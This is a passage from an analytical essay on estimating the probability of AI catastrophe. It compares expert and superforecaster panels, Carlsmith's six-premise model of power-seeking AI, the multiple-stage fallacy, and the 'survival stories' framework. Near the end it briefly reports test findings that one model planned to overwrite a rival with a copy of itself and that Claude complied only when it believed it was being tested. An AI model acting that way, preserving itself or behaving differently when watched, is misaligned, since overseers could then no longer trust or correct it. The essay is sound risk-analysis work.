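This gives a way to measure how useful a division is. There is little point in dividing futures by whether an event happens if the estimate would be almost the same either way. Whether a catastrophe begins on a Tuesday would score close to zero, while whether alignment is easy or hard would score very highly for the person in the earlier example, who put the chance of survival at either 99% or 1% depending on the answer.

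However, a high score doesn't guarantee that the answer will help anyone act. News that AI has caused large-scale deaths would be very informative, but it would come late. Two questions can also both score well even if someone who knows the answer to one would learn little from the other. The scores also depend on who is forecasting. The experts tended to value questions about alignment more than the superforecasters did, though the groups were too small to be sure.

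The scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, when the questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters revise their views as they predicted.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and of one from any cause, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of any catastrophe. The researchers also calculated AI's share of the total risk separately for each person, which avoids the problem with medians. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

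The experts disagreed about what belongs in that share. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every possible catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others saw dangers such as nuclear war as largely separate from AI. If a gang used an AI model to design a virus, one expert might count the deaths as an AI catastrophe and another as a pandemic. Two experts could therefore agree on the probability of every scenario and still report different shares for AI.

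The division by speed of progress seems more useful. The median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and by 2030 it should be roughly clear whether progress is slow or rapid.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divided AI risk much more finely, into 24 kinds, and did not ask about the whole. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the harm from each kind over three rounds, and between rounds they could see the others' answers and reasons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They put every risk above 5% even with practical,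 cost-effective safety measures.

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts thought a catastrophe likely, because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody estimated the combined risk. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group of 34 to 163 experts rated each one. Similarly, the estimates that added up to 164% came from different groups of doctors.

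Comparing the two panels suggests that the estimates for the parts may be too high. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The experts seem to have put about a quarter of that probability before 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by then. Yet Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though a million deaths is a far higher threshold than 50. The way the researchers divided the risk may partly explain the higher figure, but their definition of catastrophe also includes harms to rights and privacy, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it.

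### What the resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

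Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply extending the current trend, although the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Forecasters who did well were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The results therefore give little reason to trust one group's estimate of the total risk over the other's.

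The benchmark results give a reason to reconsider one factor, the speed of AI progress. Someone who has split their risk estimate by speed of progress can update it without starting again. Suppose they accept the 2026 panel's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If they ignore anything in between and think the two speeds equally likely, their overall estimate is 6%. If the benchmark results then raise their chance of rapid progress to 90%, the estimate becomes 90% × 10% + 10% × 2% = 9.2%.

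## Estimates of AI catastrophe built from steps and branches

For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates searched two online forums for models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each step a probability. The search found eleven. One was the report by Carlsmith, who multiplied six probabilities to get about 5%, and the other ten were reviews of that report.

The forecasting organisation Good Judgment later put Carlsmith's six premises to superforecasters. They answered alone at first, then discussed the questions as a team, and finished in May 2023. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their medians with his own answers. Each probability supposes that the premises above it are true:

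| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
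| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| *Product* | *5%* | *0.2%* |

Carlsmith thinks people will want AI that can plan because so many tasks seem to need it, but he leaves a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks instead. He finds it hard to say how difficult safety will be, because developers don't directly control the goals that training produces, but training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. He gives 65% to damage of over $1 trillion because he expects some careless developers to take the risk and others to follow. He gives only 40% to the next premise, that humanity loses control of the world, because that is far worse than a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

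Of 1,000 futures that match these numbers, 350 avoid the catastrophe because nobody can build such systems by 2070, 130 because the incentives are too weak, and 312 because safety turns out not to be much harder. In another 73 the damage stays below $1 trillion, in 81 people stop the AI before it takes over, and in 3 the loss of power isn't a catastrophe. The remaining 51 futures end in catastrophe.

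Carlsmith's total varied widely, from about 1% to about 40%, when he tried low and high values for the premises. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, though Bates could find no new numbers for the separate premises. Small increases would have been enough, since raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives a total of 10.4%.

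The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix merges the last three premises into a 20% chance that unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe, and it also comes to about 5%. He doubted that merging premises removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The superforecasters' total is lower than Carlsmith's mostly because they thought damage from power-seeking AI was much less likely to lead to an existential catastrophe. Given over $1 trillion of such damage by 2070, their numbers imply a 2% chance of existential catastrophe, while his imply 38%. They nearly agreed with him about the chance of that much damage, at 10% against his 14%. They also gave the first three premises, which include the arrival of powerful AI and the difficulty of making it safe, a combined probability of 42%, twice his 21%. The two totals alone don't show where the forecasts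 differ, so the division was clearly useful here.

Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure that their skill extends to events decades away. He also sees the last premise as largely a question of ethics, so he has less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

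The superforecasters also directly estimated the probability that all six premises were true. Their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Such a gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives them 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and the third gives both 20%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and 20% × 20% is only 4%.

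The gap could also mean that multiplying the steps made the estimate too low. The survey asked the forecasters about this possibility, which it called the "multi-stage fallacy".

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages, including the early primaries and the accumulation of delegates, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. Fortune (2016) reports that Silver still put Trump's chances at 12% or 13% in early January 2016. Trump won the nomination.

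In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate several mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of stages. He thinks the most important is failing to update on the earlier stages. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction-market prices implied 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the later stages using his original view of Trump, when he should have pictured a world in which Trump had already passed the first four.

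An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages, and there is a 20% chance that their support is solid, which gives a 95% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise their support is shallow, and the chance for each stage is 40%. The chance of passing the first stage is then 51%, and multiplying six 51% chances gives about 2%. But the correct chance of passing all six is 15%, because a candidate who keeps passing probably has solid support. After four passes, the chance of passing the last two is 82%.

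Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. The market price implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. People who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially reluctant to give such high probabilities, and someone who wants a low estimate has a reason to add stages.

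The remaining mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Yudkowsky grants that this mistake didn't matter much in Silver's case.

Trump's victory is weak evidence against the 2%, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, but the comparison isn't quite fair to Silver, because by then the traders knew how Trump had won and who was left to oppose him, not just that he had passed four stages. Silver himself had a different explanation for the error, which was that he lacked a real statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees and quotes Silver's admission that he "acted like a pundit".

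Yudkowsky's harshest criticism is of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future technology will revive people frozen after death. A commenter who defended the criticism pointed out that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that someone would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, one explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Adjusting around 30 probabilities for links like this is hard.

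Kaufman responded to the criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, and several commenters on Yudkowsky's post sided with him. They objected that calling something a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One participant in Tetlock's forecasting project recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

### Does the criticism apply to Carlsmith?

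Carlsmith discusses the alleged fallacy in his report. He accepts that some of his steps have alternatives, so his product is a lower bound. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy it by accident when deploying it doesn't look attractive. He would therefore add one or two percentage points to his 5%. If that is about right, the alternatives raise the estimate only modestly.

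It is harder to tell whether Carlsmith updated enough on the earlier premises. If unsafe AI did $1 trillion of damage despite market pressure, regulation and the earlier accidents that he expects to serve as warnings, we would learn that the world is bad at handling this problem. That would make a complete loss of control more likely too. Carlsmith says that things would be "looking dire" at that point, but nobody can check whether his 40% estimate for a complete loss of control is high enough.

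The chain rule is valid, so a mistake in a multiple-stage estimate must come from its inputs or from what it leaves out. Carlsmith adds that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some events do require many things to happen. Someone who asks only "will AI take over by 2070?" may picture the takeover vividly and forget to consider whether people would notice and fix smaller failures first.

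Bates's survey gives a rough idea of how much multiplying the steps changes the answer. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to suppose that someone invents AGI, then estimate both the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's and the total risk directly. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, compared with an average direct estimate of 23.2%. For the 14 people who called themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimates were higher, as Yudkowsky would expect, but by much less than the superforecasters' factor of five.

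Some of that difference may come from averaging across respondents. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But the average answer for each step is 50%, and 50% × 50% is 25%. To measure the fallacy, an analyst should therefore compare each person's direct estimate with the product of that person's own answers.

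### Many ways to fail

Soares, who puts the chance of ruin above 90%, has warned against the multiple-stage fallacy. He lists many things that must go right for humanity to survive, and he expected readers to accuse him of the opposite mistake. For example, he says a careful organisation needs a workable plan for using its AI. Researchers have to do much of the safety work before they have a real AGI to study. The organisation then has to tell real solutions from fake ones, even under great pressure.

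Suppose humanity must meet fifteen requirements to survive and has an 80% chance of meeting each. If the requirements are independent, the chance of survival is 3.5%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity will handle AI competently, which would give it a 98% chance of meeting each requirement, and that otherwise it has a 72% chance of meeting each. The average chance for each requirement is still about 80%, but the chance of survival rises to 23%.

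Soares accepts this point. He says that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's competence, and that adding more of them cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. But he thinks he is probably right, and cites the American government's response to Covid, including a ban on private testing. So the figure of over 90% depends much more on his low opinion of human competence than on the length of his list. Someone who expects governments and companies to take AI more seriously than they took Covid has little reason to accept that figure.

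A commenter noticed that the list leaves out a step. Soares assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early AI with the wrong goals would almost certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which outdid 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. That is a reason to expect AI to become far better than people at many things, but it is weaker evidence that the first dangerous system would win a fight with everyone else, who would have computers and other AI systems on their side. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this part of the problem.

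Another reply to Soares is that ruin also depends partly on a chain of steps. For a particular AI project to cause a catastrophe, its system must have goals that give it a reason to take over, its developers must fail to correct those goals, the system must get access to the outside world, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. If the probabilities of these steps, each given the earlier ones, are 40%, 25%, 80% and 75%, the risk from one project is 6%.

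But there will probably be many projects, and any of them could cause the catastrophe. With ten independent projects at 6% each, the total risk is 46%. If they all succeed or fail together, it stays at 6%. The risk per project may also fall as developers gain experience. On this view, AI risk is a set of pathways, each made of steps, and limiting the number of organisations that can build dangerous systems would reduce the risk even if each organisation is fairly safe.

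Carlsmith asks whether a catastrophe happens by 2070, while Soares lists what it would take to be safe, so the two also aren't describing exact opposites. A world could reach 2070 without a catastrophe and still have no reliable way to control its AI. Carlsmith would count that as a good outcome, but it wouldn't meet Soares's requirements.

### Steps and pathways in one tree

The tree that Herrington's group built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp combines the two approaches. Each branch leads to a case by a series of steps, and the cases are alternatives to one another. (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead from alternative ways to survive.) For each case, the user estimates how likely it is and how likely a catastrophe would then be. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

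| Case | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make a catastrophe more likely | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| The danger comes from several AIs | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| It comes from one AI that has no internal model of the catastrophe | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| It comes from one AI that has such a model but doesn't expect a catastrophe | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| It comes from one AI that expects a catastrophe | 10% | 40% | 4% |
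| *Total* | *100%* | | *10.8%* |

The tree avoids one of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes because it gives every alternative its own branch, but people can still choose bad probabilities for the branches. Its total covers more than Carlsmith's, since the first row includes catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI, such as a nuclear war that would have happened anyway.

The group's guide describes the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive. In the statistical sense of "independent", two branches can't be both unless at least one has a probability of zero. An example is the 40% chance that the danger comes from several AIs and the 30% chance that it comes from one. If these branches were independent, both would be true 40% × 30% = 12% of the time, but mutually exclusive branches are never both true.

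The group probably means that the branches don't overlap, because the guide explains that raising the probability of one must lower the others. But someone who took the wording literally would combine the contributions with the rule for independent pathways and get 10.4% instead of 10.8%. The error grows with the risk. Two exclusive cases that contribute 40% each add up to 80%, but the rule for independent pathways gives 64%.

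### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Carlsmith's main calculation uses a single number for each premise, although he was very unsure about most of them. Bates argued that this uncertainty changes the result, and borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one survey respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers, and repeats the process 5,000 times.

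About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean, an average that very low values pull down more than they do an ordinary mean.

Two respondents, one who gave 90% to both steps and one who gave 10% to both, show why so many results are low. Picking one of their answers at random for each step gives four equally likely products of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers, but the median is only 9%. As Bates explains, a low answer at one step makes the whole product low, and a high answer at another can't make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a risk of about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it.

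Bates's arithmetic is correct, but critics hold that the mean is the right probability to use for a bet. In 400 imagined worlds, with 100 for each of the four products, a catastrophe happens in 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100, or 25%. A bet that wins £80 if there is a catastrophe and loses £20 if there isn't would gain £5 on average. Someone who used the median of 9% would expect to lose about £11 and would turn the bet down.

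This seems correct. An estimate of how likely a catastrophe is should account for uncertainty about the steps, and the mean already does. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations was nearly 10%, about six times the headline figure. Bates replied that the choice of average matters less than the spread of results, because a single number hides the difference between a moderate risk and one that is probably tiny but might be enormous.

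The spread would be useful to a funder if it showed what to investigate. In Bates's simulations, whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity separated low-risk from high-risk results better than any other step, except whether people deliberately order an AI to cause a catastrophe. Respondents as a whole gave disempowerment a probability of 57% at this step and experts gave it 76%, and Bates attributes almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals to this step. Carlsmith's disagreement with the superforecasters points to the same question, so research into whether people could contain such an AI looks valuable.

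However, the simulation mixes answers from different people. In the example, the two respondents had totals of 81% and 1%, and mixing their answers lowered the mean from 41% to 25%. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, Bates's method makes even the mean too low. Its results also show how much the respondents disagree, not that half of all possible worlds are safe.

### Guesses all the way down

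Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that the inputs are guesses. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Car insurers, for example, can use records of similar drivers. Asteroid researchers have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how their frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any they have observed.

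Neither method works for AI catastrophe. There are no similar cases. The extinction of an animal species and the industrial revolution are poor guides to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. There is also no theory comparable to the asteroid model. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates shaky, and note that the estimates don't address loss of control. They could help estimate the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, but not of the other five.

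That leaves judgement, and they argue that a good track record wouldn't show whose judgement to trust. Suppose two forecasters each predict a different set of events. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Each would need to make around a trillion forecasts for you to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score. A person could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still overestimate rare disasters by a factor of a thousand.

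They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is terrifyingly powerful are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. Carlsmith had a similar worry about himself, because most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it.

This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement. Dividing the risk into six guesses doesn't supply the missing evidence, and the product can look more scientific than a single guess. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far if they mean that governments should ignore such estimates. Carlsmith points out that people's actions often amount to bets about the future, even when nobody has made a forecast. A government that does nothing about AI is betting that the risk is small, and it has no reference class or theory to support that bet either. Narayanan and Kapoor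 would answer that a government needs a better justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. That is reasonable for burdensome restrictions, but less so for precautions that impose little burden.

As with an estimate split by speed of progress, the separate guesses are easier to correct than the total. Someone who raises Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 95% because of recent progress, and keeps his other numbers, gets a total of 7.5% instead of 5%. The other numbers may need to change too, because if advanced AI arrives sooner, researchers will have less time to learn how to make it safe.

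## The debate over four ways humanity might survive AI

Carlsmith's method lists what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from the other end and ask how humanity might avoid one. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise could fail in two main ways, which gives four "survival stories":

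| Story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Money, talent and recent trends all favour further progress |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Rivals in a race would all have to agree |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI and people compete for resources and control |
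| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI systems that want to destroy humanity | Every safeguard depends on something fallible |

Doom here means either extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a world where AI governs but people remain largely free in their personal lives.

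Some of the stories are much less likely because the period is a few thousand years. Accidents have turned people against technologies before, as the Hindenburg disaster did with airships, but Cappelen and colleagues point out that none of these reactions has lasted a thousand years. Small yearly risks also add up. If oversight had an independent 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

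Each story works as a layer of protection, and doom requires all four to fail. To estimate the risk, you judge each layer on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(no alignment | neither plateau) × P(no oversight | none of the other three)

Suppose each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail. Out of 1,600 possible futures, a technical plateau saves humanity in 800, a ban in 400, alignment in 200 and oversight in 100. The remaining 100, or 6.25%, end in doom.

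This order prevents double counting. If the science is too hard and humanity also bans the research, that case can be counted under either story. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island and hoping for a boat from either of two companies. To work out the chance of rescue, you need only the chance that the first company sends a boat and the chance that the second does if the first doesn't.

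They work out the risk for several imaginary assessors:

| Assessor | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

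Two of their other figures are wrong. They write that the strong optimist gives humanity 6,561 times the pessimist's chance of survival, but that is the ratio of the two chances of doom. The chances of survival, 99.99% and 34.39%, differ by a factor of about 2.9. They also write that a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, faces a risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 24% is the result for five stories.

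Neither slip affects their main claim that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still has to give alignment and oversight together a 75% chance of working if both plateaus fail to get the risk down to 5%, because 20% × 25% = 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each story make the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable.

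### Grossi's recalculation

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) takes the 50% figures to represent having no idea whether each layer will work, and argues that someone in that position should put the risk higher. People will probably use AI to supervise AI, so some oversight would depend on aligned AI and be unavailable once alignment has failed. Grossi considers oversight equally likely to be of this kind or of a kind that doesn't need aligned AI, so he halves its chance of working from 50% to 25%. Of the 200 futures that reach the last layer, oversight now saves 50 instead of 100, and the risk rises to 9.375%.

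He then adds a third kind of oversight, which controls dangerous AI by banning research into it and disappears if the ban fails. Only a third of the 50% is left, so the risk becomes

50% × 50% × 50% × 83.3% = 10.4%

Grossi calls the first change roughly a 33% increase, but 9.375% is half as much again as 6.25%.

A more serious problem is that the original 50% was already the chance of oversight working if the other three layers had failed. That estimate should have excluded any method that needs aligned AI, so removing those methods again counts the failure of alignment twice.

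Grossi's assumptions also conflict with each other. He assumes that aligned AI would always provide oversight, so if alignment has a 50% chance once both plateaus have failed, oversight by aligned AI must have a 50% chance too. On his view, the other kind of oversight is equally likely and never occurs together with alignment, so it would have to work in every future where alignment failed. The risk of doom would then be zero.

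His argument is more useful as a warning about how people arrive at the 50%. In his version of the island example, the second company learns about you either from the first company's crew or from your distress signal. If the first company sends nobody, the second can learn about you only from the signal. Someone who estimated the second company's chances without taking this into account would be too hopeful, and people could easily make the same mistake about oversight.

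Cappelen and colleagues say that a reader could add a catch-all layer for "other survival stories". Grossi gives this layer a 50% chance, which halves the risk to 3.125%. He then supposes that we discover four separate stories inside the catch-all and gives each a 50% chance, which lowers the risk to 0.39%.

The last step isn't coherent either. If the catch-all has a 50% chance in total and contains four equally promising stories, each has about a 16% chance, given that the ones before it fail, and the risk stays at 3.125%. Giving each story 50% raises the catch-all's total chance to 94%, which makes sense only if the discovery showed that the prospects of survival were far better than anyone had thought.

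Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly assign the catch-all a probability, or even a range. People are bad at foreseeing what a technology will do. Inventors first developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephones. In his view, people can at most give a probability of doom that depends on what they assume about the catch-all.

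### How much depends on the 50%

All of these calculations use the principle of indifference, and the answer changes with the list. Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, names three routes to survival: a severe technical obstacle, alignment that turns out to be much easier than expected, and an effective moratorium. He doesn't claim that they divide the possibilities cleanly. An assessor with no information could use his list, or several others:

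| List of possibilities | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives or it doesn't, equally likely | 50% |
| Two premises, each with a 50% chance | 25% |
| Four survival stories and doom, all equally likely | 20% |
| Häggström's three routes, each with a 50% chance | 12.5% |
| Four survival stories, each with a 50% chance | 6.25% |
| The same four stories and a catch-all | 3.1% |

*The Principles of Probability* points out that the "it does or it doesn't" reasoning in the first row would also give a book of unknown colour a 50% chance of being red, 50% of being black and 50% of being blue.

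Cappelen and colleagues don't claim that ignorance justifies assigning 50% to each story. The moderate optimist is one of several examples, and they give reasons for doubting each story. So Grossi's recalculation does little to undermine their method, but it shows that 6.25% is not a neutral starting point.

### Layers that affect one another

Multiplying each layer's general chance of failing would understate the risk if the layers tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. One is that developers may be unwilling to make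 the sacrifices that safety requires, which could undermine both alignment and oversight, and probably a ban as well.

Cappelen and colleagues hold that the four stories face structurally independent difficulties, though they accept some overlap between alignment and oversight. Grossi adds that pursuing one story can make another less likely. Research lost funding after several nuclear accidents, and he suggests this delayed safer reactors. Similarly, a failed attempt to ban AI might leave people with outdated tools for controlling it.

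The method can handle this if the assessor compares strategies. Suppose a technical plateau and alignment each have a 50% chance. If nobody tries for a ban, oversight also has a 50% chance of working, and the risk is 12.5%. If people try for a ban and fail, oversight has only a 30% chance of working. An attempt with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 8.75%, but one with a 20% chance raises it to 14%.

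Preventing an accident can also make a later catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger AI gets past the old safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, not letting accidents happen.

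### Bounds from opposite ends

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025), Dung argues that the four stories omit a way humanity could survive. There could be many superhuman AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, but if any one of them tried to take over, the others would stop it. Humanity would then survive even though AI is extremely powerful, nobody has aligned it and people no longer supervise it.

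Cappelen and colleagues mention this "multipolar" story but treat it as a limiting case of oversight. Dung thinks it fits poorly there, because they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Their arguments against oversight may not apply to it either. No single human has been able to wipe out humanity, and a large group that wanted to would struggle to coordinate. The same might be true of AI systems.

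This kind of estimate is too high if it overlooks a survival story, while the usual kind is too low if it overlooks a pathway to disaster. Dung therefore proposes using both methods, the first for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound.

Cappelen and colleagues, like Carlsmith, multiply the probabilities of conditions for a catastrophe. But Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could also happen without all six of his premises being true. The product for the four survival stories is an upper bound, because all four must fail for doom to happen, but their failure may not be enough to cause it.

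Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 4% and the chance of destruction through misuse without such a takeover at 2%. The total risk is then at least 6%. If the assessor also thinks the four survival stories would all fail in 20% of futures, the risk is between 6% and 20%. New destruction stories raise the lower bound, and new survival stories reduce the upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

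Dung doesn't think a catch-all category would serve the same purpose, because a scenario can't influence someone's estimate if they haven't thought of it. Classifying the multipolar scenario as oversight doesn't help if the assessor considered only human inspectors when estimating the chance that oversight would work.

These bounds hold only if the individual judgements are sound. Suppose someone gives alignment an 80% chance and the other three stories 50% each, for an upper bound of 2.5%. If the evidence supports only a 30% chance of alignment, the upper bound should be 8.75%. Even if a missing fifth story had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four failed, the risk would be 7%, still well above 2.5%. Dung's test wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because someone too optimistic about AI will probably also set the lower bound too low.

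The chance of alignment is disputed. In *Defending Alignment* (2025), Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues give too little reason to doubt it. Nation-states also have long-term goals that conflict with other people's, but that alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Power is useful for many purposes, but a father who wants enough of it to look after his children needn't want as much as possible. Cappelen and colleagues also cite a list of almost 100 alignment failures as evidence against a common training method based on human feedback, but Svarc finds that half of the examples are older than the method.

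In their published replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that states deter one another because their strengths are comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter a far more powerful AI. They also cite newer evidence from two tests. In one, a model planned to overwrite a competing model with a copy of itself. In the other, Anthropic's Claude behaved as its testers wanted only when it thought it was in the test environment.

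With the other three stories at 50%, raising the probability of the alignment story from 10% to 90% cuts the upper bound from 11.25% to 1.25%. Dung's method doesn't settle that disagreement.

The upper bound can also fail if a layer seems to work but doesn't prevent disaster. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a fully aligned AI pursues human goals, and that the people who control it could use it to subjugate everyone else. By the strict definition this isn't an alignment story, because the AI's goals didn't prevent the disaster. But an assessor who asks only whether engineers can make AI do what people want would conclude that alignment had succeeded.

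Both bounds must also concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5% covers the period to 2070, which falls within the next few thousand years, so the difference in timeframe isn't a problem. But some of his catastrophes might leave people with considerable personal freedom under AI rule, which Cappelen and colleagues don't count as doom, so his figure is not automatically a lower bound for theirs.

### Slow harm and miserable survival

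Another commentary, Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), raises cases that are hard to place in any of the four stories. Vredenburgh argues that humanity might keep its numbers and its autonomy but live so badly that the outcome is as bad as extinction, which could happen, for instance, if AI systems took most of the world's resources.

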